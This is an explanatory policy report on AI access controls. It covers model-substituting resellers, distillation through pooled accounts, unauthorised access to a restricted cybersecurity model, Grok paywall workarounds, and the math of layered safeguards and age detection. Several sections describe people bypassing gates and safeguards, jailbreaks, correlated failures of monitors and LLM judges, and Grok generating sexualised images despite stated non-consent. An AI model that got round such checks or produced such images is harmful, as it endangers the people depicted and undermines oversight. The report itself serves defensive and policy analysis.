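Some people who think they have bypassed an access gate are using a different model. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, searched the published code of academic papers for unofficial services that offer access to AI models. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called a commercial language model, 21 of which used at least one unofficial service. They then traced those services through other code and identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

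The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services, treating each model at each service as a separate endpoint, for a total of 24. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.5%) matched the right one but deviated substantially from the official version. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time, so error is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

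Despite the audit's eleven failures, 15 of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models still appeared to give access to a model from the company the customer wanted. Seven of the 18 failed, but four of those matched a newer or larger model from the same company, and only three matched a small Chinese model. The other four failures were among the six endpoints for DeepSeek's models, which no American company restricts. The audit covered only three services and no Claude models, so its percentages should not be applied to the whole market.

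An unofficial service may perform badly even when it supplies the model it advertises. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones. Qian cites this drop as a sign that resellers swap models, but all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identity test, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

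Safeguards were not consistently weaker through the unofficial services. When the researchers tried known ways of tricking models into harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through these services than through Google's, while GPT-5 mini sometimes gave slightly more harmful ones. If a reseller passes requests to the real model, users still encounter that model's trained refusals. If it secretly substitutes another model, they encounter whatever safeguards that model has.

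### Why there is no circumvention rate

Researchers who study age checks can survey families, but nobody knows how many people try to get past regional blocks on AI models or how many succeed. Anthropic's figures leave out people the block stopped at sign-up, people who never tried, and people who got through without being detected.

Some people got past these controls without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. In a survey, that customer would have reported using Kimi.

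Counting accounts or exchanges doesn't show how many people get past the checks, because one person can use hundreds of accounts and hundreds of people can share one. A distillation campaign needs millions of exchanges, but someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only a dozen, so the totals are almost useless for tracking people who want such instructions. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September could reflect more evasion, better detection or both.

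The closest available figure to a bypass rate is that 21 of 92 academic projects, about 23%, used an unofficial service. But the 92 included researchers in countries where the official services were available, and some of those who chose a reseller may have wanted the discount. The papers are also from 2024, before the ownership rule and the identity checks. Anthropic could provide more useful data by reporting how many identity checks it requests, how many users pass, abandon or fail them, and how many of those who pass later turn out to be resellers. This would measure how well the check works on people who are asked to complete it, but would not count those who avoid being asked.

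### Pooled accounts and the trouble with bans

When many people share a pool of accounts, the developer can't easily tell who is making each request. It sees the reseller's network address instead of the user's, and a single account's history may combine a student's homework, a company's code and a criminal's fraud. One person's requests may also be spread over many accounts. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts as well as within them, which helps with spam because the requests resemble one another. Qian argues that this would help far less against someone who split a harmful project among several accounts so that each request looked innocent.

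Protections that depend on the account are weakened most, because one account's label now applies to many unrelated people. Shah and colleagues suggested restricting people who repeatedly set off a monitor, but this also becomes less useful when the same person's next request comes through a different account.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, even without a reseller. One of the hackers Anthropic investigated in 2026 used a company's stolen AI credential for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Verifying the company's identity, however carefully, would not have revealed who the thief was.

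Users may barely notice when an account is banned. Anthropic says Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000 fraudulent ones. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider could correctly detect misuse but blame the wrong company. Qian writes that resellers can replace a banned operation within hours. A ban also cuts off everyone else who relied on the account, including the legitimate owner if the credentials were stolen.

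### What the gates still achieve

The gates still have some use. Evading them on a large scale takes thousands of accounts, which leave traces. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and followed the same timing. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Without a rule against these customers, Anthropic would have had less reason to look for them and weaker grounds for removing them.

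An account can be detected because it belongs to a pool of accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the model stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, even in some where a user disclosed a serious illness. Anthropic banned the accounts and says it often catches such accounts through its general detection of resellers. The account evidence revealed a fraud that was not visible in any one conversation.

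The gates also make access harder, though more for some users than others. A multinational that wants a contract, reliable service and a named supplier can't easily buy from an anonymous reseller, and four of the 17 services in the CISPA audit had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anyone operating on that scale has to keep replacing accounts, so the gates seem better at slowing mass extraction than at stopping a determined individual with a single dangerous question, who needs only one account for an afternoon.

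Anthropic and the US agencies both recommend measures beyond better access gates. The agencies want developers to share data, because a company that spreads its requests over several of them may look harmless to each. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. This protection is signal-triggered, so any honest customer the system wrongly suspected would get worse answers too. Anthropic has made one change that works without identifying anyone, which is that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full. This makes a stolen transcript less useful for training another model.

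Safeguards on dangerous subjects can still work after a user gets past the access gate. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Safeguards, like access gates, can therefore displace users to other models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the public.

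Anthropic makes its strongest case for knowing who its customers are in biology. It found that researchers tied to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls", while its filters worked on the subjects they were built to restrict. But a review of 30 days of activity by institutions tied to those states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with dual-use potential. A filter strict enough to stop the worrying projects would also stop many legitimate scientists, so Anthropic concludes that it will have to verify the institution behind each account.

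## What happened when Mythos Preview and Grok were restricted by access?

In 2026 two companies put access gates on capabilities their models still had, and people got past both gates almost immediately. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, only to organisations it had vetted. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put some of Grok's image editing behind a paywall after people had used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and then announced a ban on certain edits.

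### Who was meant to have Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a programme for using it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could use the same skill to break in. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have models this capable before long, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix it first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

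Because Anthropic trusted these partners, its classifiers monitored their risky requests but did not block them, so as not to interfere with their work. The model's system card, which describes its tests and protections, sorts these requests into three categories. Prohibited uses, such as developing a computer worm, almost never have an innocent purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), sometimes do. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, often do. In models for the general public, Anthropic planned to block the first category and much of the second.

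Anyone who got through the gate in April therefore had the model's full hacking ability, apart from whatever the model itself declined to do.

### The unauthorised use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, and said they were acting out of curiosity. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The claims about motive and use come from the group and an unnamed source, so they are less certain than the access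 itself, which Bloomberg saw demonstrated.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment (the systems of an outside contractor), and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's finding that the group still had access. Anthropic later reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

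The group had access to the model for about two weeks before the story broke. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests the company learned of the problem from journalists, though it may have known earlier. Its classifiers probably wouldn't have exposed the group, because they were designed to detect hacking and the group reportedly did none. Monitoring for dangerous requests is a poor way to detect unauthorized users who make harmless requests.

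David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even if each of 5,000 people had only a one-in-10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess, because although a state has more resources than a forum, nobody has produced evidence that one got in. But Anthropic's report of no other problems is only mildly reassuring, since spies would not have demonstrated their access to a reporter.

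The gate still partly worked. By early June the first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Defenders get a head start if most attackers wait longer for access than most defenders, even if some attackers get in early. But Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

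### How Anthropic widened access

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the new total at more than 200 companies and governments, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access. By Lindner's reasoning, every addition made another leak more likely. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools eventually, but it said a general release had to wait for safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

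One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, two versions of the same underlying model. In Fable, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology or chemistry, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Mythos 5 went to the partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic now described Fable's safeguards as robust enough for general release. This is hard to reconcile with what it had written the week before. It did have new evidence, including more than 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders who were paid for results and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

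Three days after the launch, the US government imposed its own access gate. After learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The order therefore also shut out any American hospitals and banks that were customers.

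Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the flaws in question were minor, that other public models could find them, and that no developer could release anything if a single narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall. Anthropic's later tests supported the second point, since every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding more often than before.

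Anthropic has since replaced its single list of partners with three tiers of access, which security teams have been able to apply for since 6 October. Teams that qualify face fewer blocks, and Glasswing members are moving to a tier called Specialized Access. The current top model still comes in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse that the vetting missed.

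Anthropic concedes in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biology skills despite the access gate, for example by stealing the model's files.

### The restrictions on Grok

People can use Grok on X, Musk's social network, or through a separate app and website. For a week from Christmas Day 2025, Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire". Of those images, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people whose age a Google model estimated as 18 or younger.

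These figures are good evidence of what people asked Grok for, but not of how many victims there were. Minimal attire includes ordinary beachwear, some of the people pictured may have asked for the images themselves, and the youngest group, whose ages an AI model guessed, includes 18-year-olds.

xAI's first response was to charge. On 9 January, the deadline that Ofcom had set for X to explain how it was protecting users, Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the separate app still made pictures for free. Someone who met the paywall on X could get round it by opening another of the same company's products.

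xAI went further in its second response, on 14 January, saying it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It said it would also geofence such images where they were illegal, and it kept the paywall so that it could hold abusers to account.

The Associated Press tested Grok the next morning. Kurtenbach reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) that people without a subscription could still edit images through a different control on X, as well as on the Grok website and app. A free account based in California also produced images of people in bikinis. xAI had restricted only some of the routes to image editing. It would presumably have found the others if it had tried every route before its announcement.

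About three weeks later, the failure was no longer limited to leftover routes. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes how nine of the agency's reporters gave Grok a series of requests after X had announced its curbs. In some cases Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when the reporter had told it that the person did not consent. A better access gate would not have helped, because the reporters were allowed to use Grok. It should have refused because of the lack of consent stated in the request.

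Tests like these show that abuse is still possible, but they don't measure how common it is. The first paywall closed image generation to most people on X, so it may well have greatly reduced the number of abusive images. Outsiders can't tell unless xAI publishes how many such images Grok made before and after each step.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether without waiting for the restrictions to work, and the Philippines was preparing to do the same. A national block protects people from images that others in their country might make with Grok, but it also prevents every harmless use there. It doesn't stop a user abroad from using Grok on a photograph of someone in Kuala Lumpur.

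### Where the investigations stand

The British investigation, which Ofcom opened on 12 January, was still open when Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was last updated on 14 October. It has narrowed to focus on whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds against the company, it can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have X blocked.

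Ofcom also found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. X fixed the flaw immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says the flaw had no direct connection to the reports about Grok, and it has set aside the part of the case about children's safety without making any findings. Ofcom plans another update before the end of the year.

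California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January. By then the European Union was also looking into possible breaches of its online safety law. Musk replied to the British that they wanted "any excuse for censorship".

### What different model behaviour would have changed

Blocking more requests to Mythos Preview would not have kept the forum group out, and if the group really did no hacking, it would hardly have affected what they did. It would have mattered if the next intruder had been a criminal. The extent of the drawbacks would have depended on which requests Anthropic blocked.

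Blocking all three categories would have ruined the project, since the third includes looking for flaws, which was the reason for giving partners the model. Blocking exploits would also have hurt the partners' work. A defender often needs to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will hurry to fix it, and Anthropic expected partners to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. But Anthropic itself describes harmless requests for prohibited uses as very rare, so blocking those uses would have barely affected the partners, and the block would have applied equally to anyone who got in by mistake. Anthropic's reason for not blocking them was that the release was small and targeted, which was true only as long as the gate kept other people out.

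With access limited to about 50 organisations, most of them well known, Anthropic could reasonably have judged that false alarms would do more damage than leaks. Classifiers make mistakes, and a security team analysing a real worm may look much like someone writing one. That judgement was easier to defend for the 11 launch partners than for the thousands of employees and contractors who work for them.

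Most customers hardly notice Fable's stricter safeguards, because its classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. But in Anthropic's tests, the original Fable's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, and Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate security work might also be routed to the weaker model. For the minority of users who do this kind of work, the safeguards remove most of the reason to want the model, so Anthropic needs a second version behind an access gate.

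Grok's case is simpler because the acceptability of undressing a woman in a photograph depends on her consent, and she isn't in the conversation. xAI's gates, payment and location, don't show whether she agreed. A subscriber in a country without a relevant law could pass both and still make a picture that humiliates a woman in Leeds.

If Grok had refused to put real people in revealing clothing, however users accessed it, most of the images would probably have been prevented, although some users would have found wordings that got past the refusal and others would have switched to a different tool. The refusal would also have blocked some harmless requests, such as those from a swimwear shop or a woman editing her own holiday photo, because the model can't check who is in a picture or what they have agreed to. These users would have been inconvenienced but not harmed. A narrower rule, refusing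 whenever the user says the person has not consented, would have blocked fewer harmless requests and still covered the ones Reuters described. Refusing to make sexual images of children would not have blocked any legitimate requests.

xAI came close to accepting this on 14 January, when it extended the ban to paying users. Its argument for keeping the paywall is also sound as far as it goes. A payment record can help investigators trace someone who gets past a refusal, although by then the picture exists and may already have spread.

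## How much protection does a second layer add when the gate leaks?

A second layer only helps with people who got past the first, so its value depends on how well it works on them. A filter that stops 80% of dangerous requests in a lab test may stop far fewer from users who have just beaten an age check.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that an access gate misses a share m₁ of the people it should stop, and a safeguard behind it misses a share m₂ of the cases it should catch. If the safeguard works equally well whether or not the gate has failed, the two are independent, and the chance that a harmful interaction passes both is:

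P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂

If their failures are independent, a gate that misses 40% and a safeguard that misses 20% together miss 8%. Each further independent layer multiplies the result by its own miss rate, so the total soon looks tiny. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

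A more general formula covers both extremes and everything else:

P(both miss) = m₁ × P(the second misses, given that the first missed)

Adding a third layer multiplies the overall miss rate by the chance that the third layer misses given that the first two did. Testing each layer separately gives m₁ and m₂ but not this conditional probability, which has to be measured on people the gate wrongly let in.

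In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write the same quantity as m₁ × m₂ plus a covariance, which measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same cases. The pair performs worse than the product suggests if the covariance is positive, and better if it is negative. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". In some experiments with separately written software, the covariance was much larger than the product.

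### A hypothetical service with a million would-be users

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Of 1,000,000 people who want to use a chatbot, 100,000 are minors. An age gate stops 60% of the minors and, for simplicity, no adults. That leaves 40,000 minors among 940,000 users, or 4.3%. The 40% leakage rate is not an estimate, because measured rates vary too much between types of age check.

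A detector behind the gate uses conversations to identify likely minors. It catches 80% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. If it is independent of the gate, it flags 32,000 minors, misses 8,000 and flags 45,000 adults, so 58% of the users it flags are adults.

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a system for detecting computer intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high catch rate, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. In the example, the detector could flag only about 0.4% of adults for nine in ten flagged users to be minors.

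A better gate makes the detector's flags less reliable. With no gate, the detector would flag 80,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so 64% of its flags would be right. With a gate that stopped 95% of minors, it would flag 4,000 minors and the same 45,000 adults, so only 8% would be right. The better gate would still help, since just 1,000 minors would go undetected. But a company that looked only at complaints from adults might decide the detector was no longer worth running.

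Now suppose that the detector catches only half of the minors who passed the gate, so it misses 20,000 instead of 8,000. This could happen even if it catches 80% of all minors in a test, provided that it would have caught all 60,000 whom the gate stopped. In that case the gate makes no difference to the number of undetected minors, because the detector alone would also have missed 20,000.

Two layers can miss the same people even when they share no technology and nobody is trying to evade them. Say that half of the 100,000 minors are aged 13 to 15 and half are 16 or 17. The gate misses 20% of the younger group and 60% of the older, while the detector misses 5% and 35%. The averages are still 40% and 20%, and within each group the layers' misses are independent. Yet 500 younger and 10,500 older teenagers get past both layers, 11,000 in all, because older teenagers are harder for either layer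 to distinguish from adults. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since an overall average hides this kind of overlap.

### Protections that wait for the gate's answer

If a protection applies only to accounts that the service believes belong to minors, the chance that it misses a minor believed to be an adult is 1, so the formula becomes m₁ × 1 = m₁, however good the protection is.

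Suppose the company in the example has a strict filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but runs it only on accounts that the detector has flagged. If each of the 40,000 minors makes one dangerous request, the filter lets through 320 from the flagged minors and never examines the 8,000 from the others. Raising the filter's block rate to 99.9% would block another 288 requests, while raising the detector's catch rate from 80% to 81% would block another 396. A weaker filter that blocked only 90% but ran on every account would let through 4,000 requests, less than half of the 8,320 that get through when the strict filter runs only on flagged accounts.

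ChatGPT has a second layer of protection against false birth dates. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company uses signals such as general topics and times of use to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and it can switch on teen protections even if the user gave an adult's birth date. But the two layers are not fully separate. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age among the signals, so a false age can weaken both. OpenAI tries to limit the damage by defaulting to the safer version when it is unsure.

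Adults whom the system wrongly places in the teen version can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account, so the adult isn't flagged again. But if the selfie check mistakes a seventeen-year-old for an adult, the teenager loses both the teen protections and the system most likely to detect the error.

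OpenAI could keep predicting a user's age after verification and ask for another check only when the evidence strongly contradicted the first result. This would bother some adults and remove a privacy option, because OpenAI currently lets people verify their age if they don't want it predicted.

### Do real safeguards fail together?

Software engineers have long known that separately built systems make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. The paper also describes newer work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote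 gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

A second layer can still help despite such results. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that combining different versions makes software somewhat more reliable. They also concluded that nobody can say how reliable a particular combination is without assessing the extent to which its parts fail together, which is hard.

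The most relevant measurements for AI come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One check was a fixed set of rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

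The second judge still halved the misses, but multiplying the judges' miss rates would have predicted a ninefold reduction. Using a judge from a different company brought no clear advantage. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap arose because some cases were hard for any model, since the estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. The study detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but this does not prove that they were independent. Nobody was adapting their behaviour to get past the checks, so a real attacker might do better against either combination.

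Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Extra rules reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges would have stopped every additional action those rules caught. A layer that fails in different places from the others can still perform poorly. On unfamiliar types of action, the original rules missed 53%.

Several layers can fail at once when they rely on the same input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tested a system in which three AI reviewers decided on unsafe tasks by majority vote. The vote went wrong 0.4% of the time under normal conditions and 99.6% of the time when the reviewers shared a faulty observation. A false age in an account record could similarly mislead every safeguard that reads it. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration,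 not a default fact" and lists training data, base models, policies and infrastructure among the things layers may share.

Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, but it plausibly suggests that investing in a technique that fails in different circumstances is often better than investing in a more reliable one that duplicates existing protection. Littlewood and Strigini similarly want each layer to be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

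For the hypothetical age gate, that means a detector that is good at detecting 16- and 17-year-olds. If the detector missed 5% of that group and 35% of those aged 13 to 15, instead of the reverse, the two layers would together miss 5,000 minors instead of 11,000, though each layer's average miss rate would stay the same. But 3,500 of the 5,000 would be aged 13 to 15, up from 500. If younger teenagers are much more vulnerable to the harm in question, the company should prefer the detector that misses more minors in total.

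### When is it worth restricting an answer for everyone?

An unconditional protection avoids the problem of identifying minors, but everyone else pays for it. Let p be the share of people asking for something who are at risk from the answer. Let H be the harm that a restriction avoids for each of them, and C its cost to each other user. Among N people, the restriction avoids harm worth pNH and costs (1 − p)NC. It is worthwhile if:

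pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H)

If all 40,000 minors in the example are at risk and a restriction would inconvenience all 900,000 adults, it would affect 22.5 adults for every minor at risk. The company should therefore restrict an answer for everyone only if the harm to a minor (H) is more than 22.5 times the inconvenience to an adult (C). It should restrict the answer if H is 100 times C, but not if H is 10 times C.

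Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit of treating a sick patient corresponds to H, and the harm of treating a healthy one corresponds to C.

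Adding the detector changes the calculation, because the company can treat flagged and unflagged users differently.

| Hypothetical group | Minors | Adults | A restriction is worthwhile if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passed the gate | 40,000 | 900,000 | 22.5 × C |
| Flagged, if the detector catches 80% | 32,000 | 45,000 | 1.4 × C |
| Not flagged, if it catches 80% | 8,000 | 855,000 | 107 × C |
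| Flagged, if it catches 50% | 20,000 | 45,000 | 2.3 × C |
| Not flagged, if it catches 50% | 20,000 | 855,000 | 43 × C |

Even a detector that is usually wrong when it flags someone can therefore justify a modest restriction on flagged users. It also weakens the case for restricting unflagged users, though by less if it misses more of the minors who got in. If H is 60 times C, the company should leave unflagged users unrestricted if the detector catches 80% of those minors, but restrict them if it catches only half, so a company that wrongly assumed independence would choose the wrong policy.

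Not all minors are at risk, and some adults are. Suppose that a particular answer would harm one in ten of the minors and one in a hundred of the adults. Then 4,000 minors and 9,000 adults would be at risk, or 1.4% of all users, and H would have to exceed 71 times C. Most of the people at risk would be adults, whom even a perfect age gate would let in. The relevant p is the share at risk among people who make that particular request, which may be much higher or lower than the share among all users.

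Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. If p includes only people whom the answer would hurt, H should be the full harm to one of them. If p includes every minor, H should be the average harm over all minors, most of whom may come to no harm. H must also be reduced by any harm the refusal does, such as driving away a girl who needed help.

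H is lower still when the information is easy to find elsewhere, because the restriction prevents less harm. If 80% of the people at risk would find the same answer on another website and come to the same harm, only a fifth of H remains, and the original H would have to exceed 112.5 times C. But adults can look elsewhere too, so C also falls. If it falls by the same proportion, the threshold returns to 22.5. Easy availability therefore favours answering only if it reduces H by a larger proportion than C.

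Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, contains a version of this reasoning without the algebra. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. By the formula, Anthropic must think that one misuse of such a task does at least 999 times as much harm as one needless refusal, or about a million times as much at the one-in-a-million threshold. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

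Anthropic also counts the free availability of information as a reason for Claude to answer, for example when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. But it wants Claude to hesitate over a request for detailed instructions, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

The constitution adds that Claude need not be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have independent safeguards. This amounts to reducing H by the share of harm those safeguards would prevent. The reduction is reasonable only if they catch the requests that Claude wrongly answers. If they mostly catch requests it would have refused anyway, H should hardly change.

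### Who gets past a gate

The people who get past a gate are not a random sample of those it was meant to stop. They may be more determined or skilled than average, or have more adult friends who can help them. Littlewood and Strigini note the common objection that anyone who can defeat one defence can easily defeat two copies of it. Repeated attempts also work against filters, as they do against age checks. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one answer.

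A gate selects for determined people only to the extent that it is hard to pass. University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents in which only around two-thirds of those under 16 reported meeting any age check in the first three months of the ban, so the rest did not have to be determined to get through.

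Suppose that 30,000 of the hypothetical 40,000 minors got in through ordinary errors and 10,000 by deliberate evasion. The detector catches 80% of the first group but only 30% of the second, who are more careful about what they reveal. Overall, it catches 67.5% and misses 13,000. If the company then fixes the ordinary errors, only the 10,000 evaders remain. The detector's catch rate falls to 30%, but it misses only 7,000 minors. The company should not blame the detector for the lower rate, but it should stop using 67.5% to predict how many minors go undetected.

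People who are determined to get past a gate don't necessarily intend to do anything dangerous. In a survey taken shortly before the Australian ban, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* found that 75% of 10- to 15-year-olds intended to keep using social media. The participants were relatively well-off and urban, and their intentions may not match their behaviour, but a group that large can hardly consist mainly of unusually reckless or troubled children. It is still unclear whether children who get past age checks are more vulnerable than those who don't.

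Selection can also raise or lower the threshold. If evaders are more likely than other users to misuse an answer, p is higher and the case for restricting it is stronger. But someone who worked to defeat a gate will probably also look for the answer elsewhere, so a refusal may prevent less harm. A fifteen-year-old who got in because nobody checked her age may give up after one refusal, so the restriction could prevent nearly all of the harm in her case.

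## Can a chatbot tell that it is talking to a child?

To find the children its age gate missed, a service needs some evidence of its users' ages. Chatbots get more of this evidence than most services, because children ask them about homework, games and television. Many children also use them. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children use them, compared with two-thirds of adults.

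Protecting a child this way requires a chatbot to have three separate abilities: inferring her age, saying what it inferred, and acting on it. A chatbot may guess that a user is nine, say so when asked, and then carry on as before, as five popular chatbots did in the most detailed test so far.

### How the audit worked

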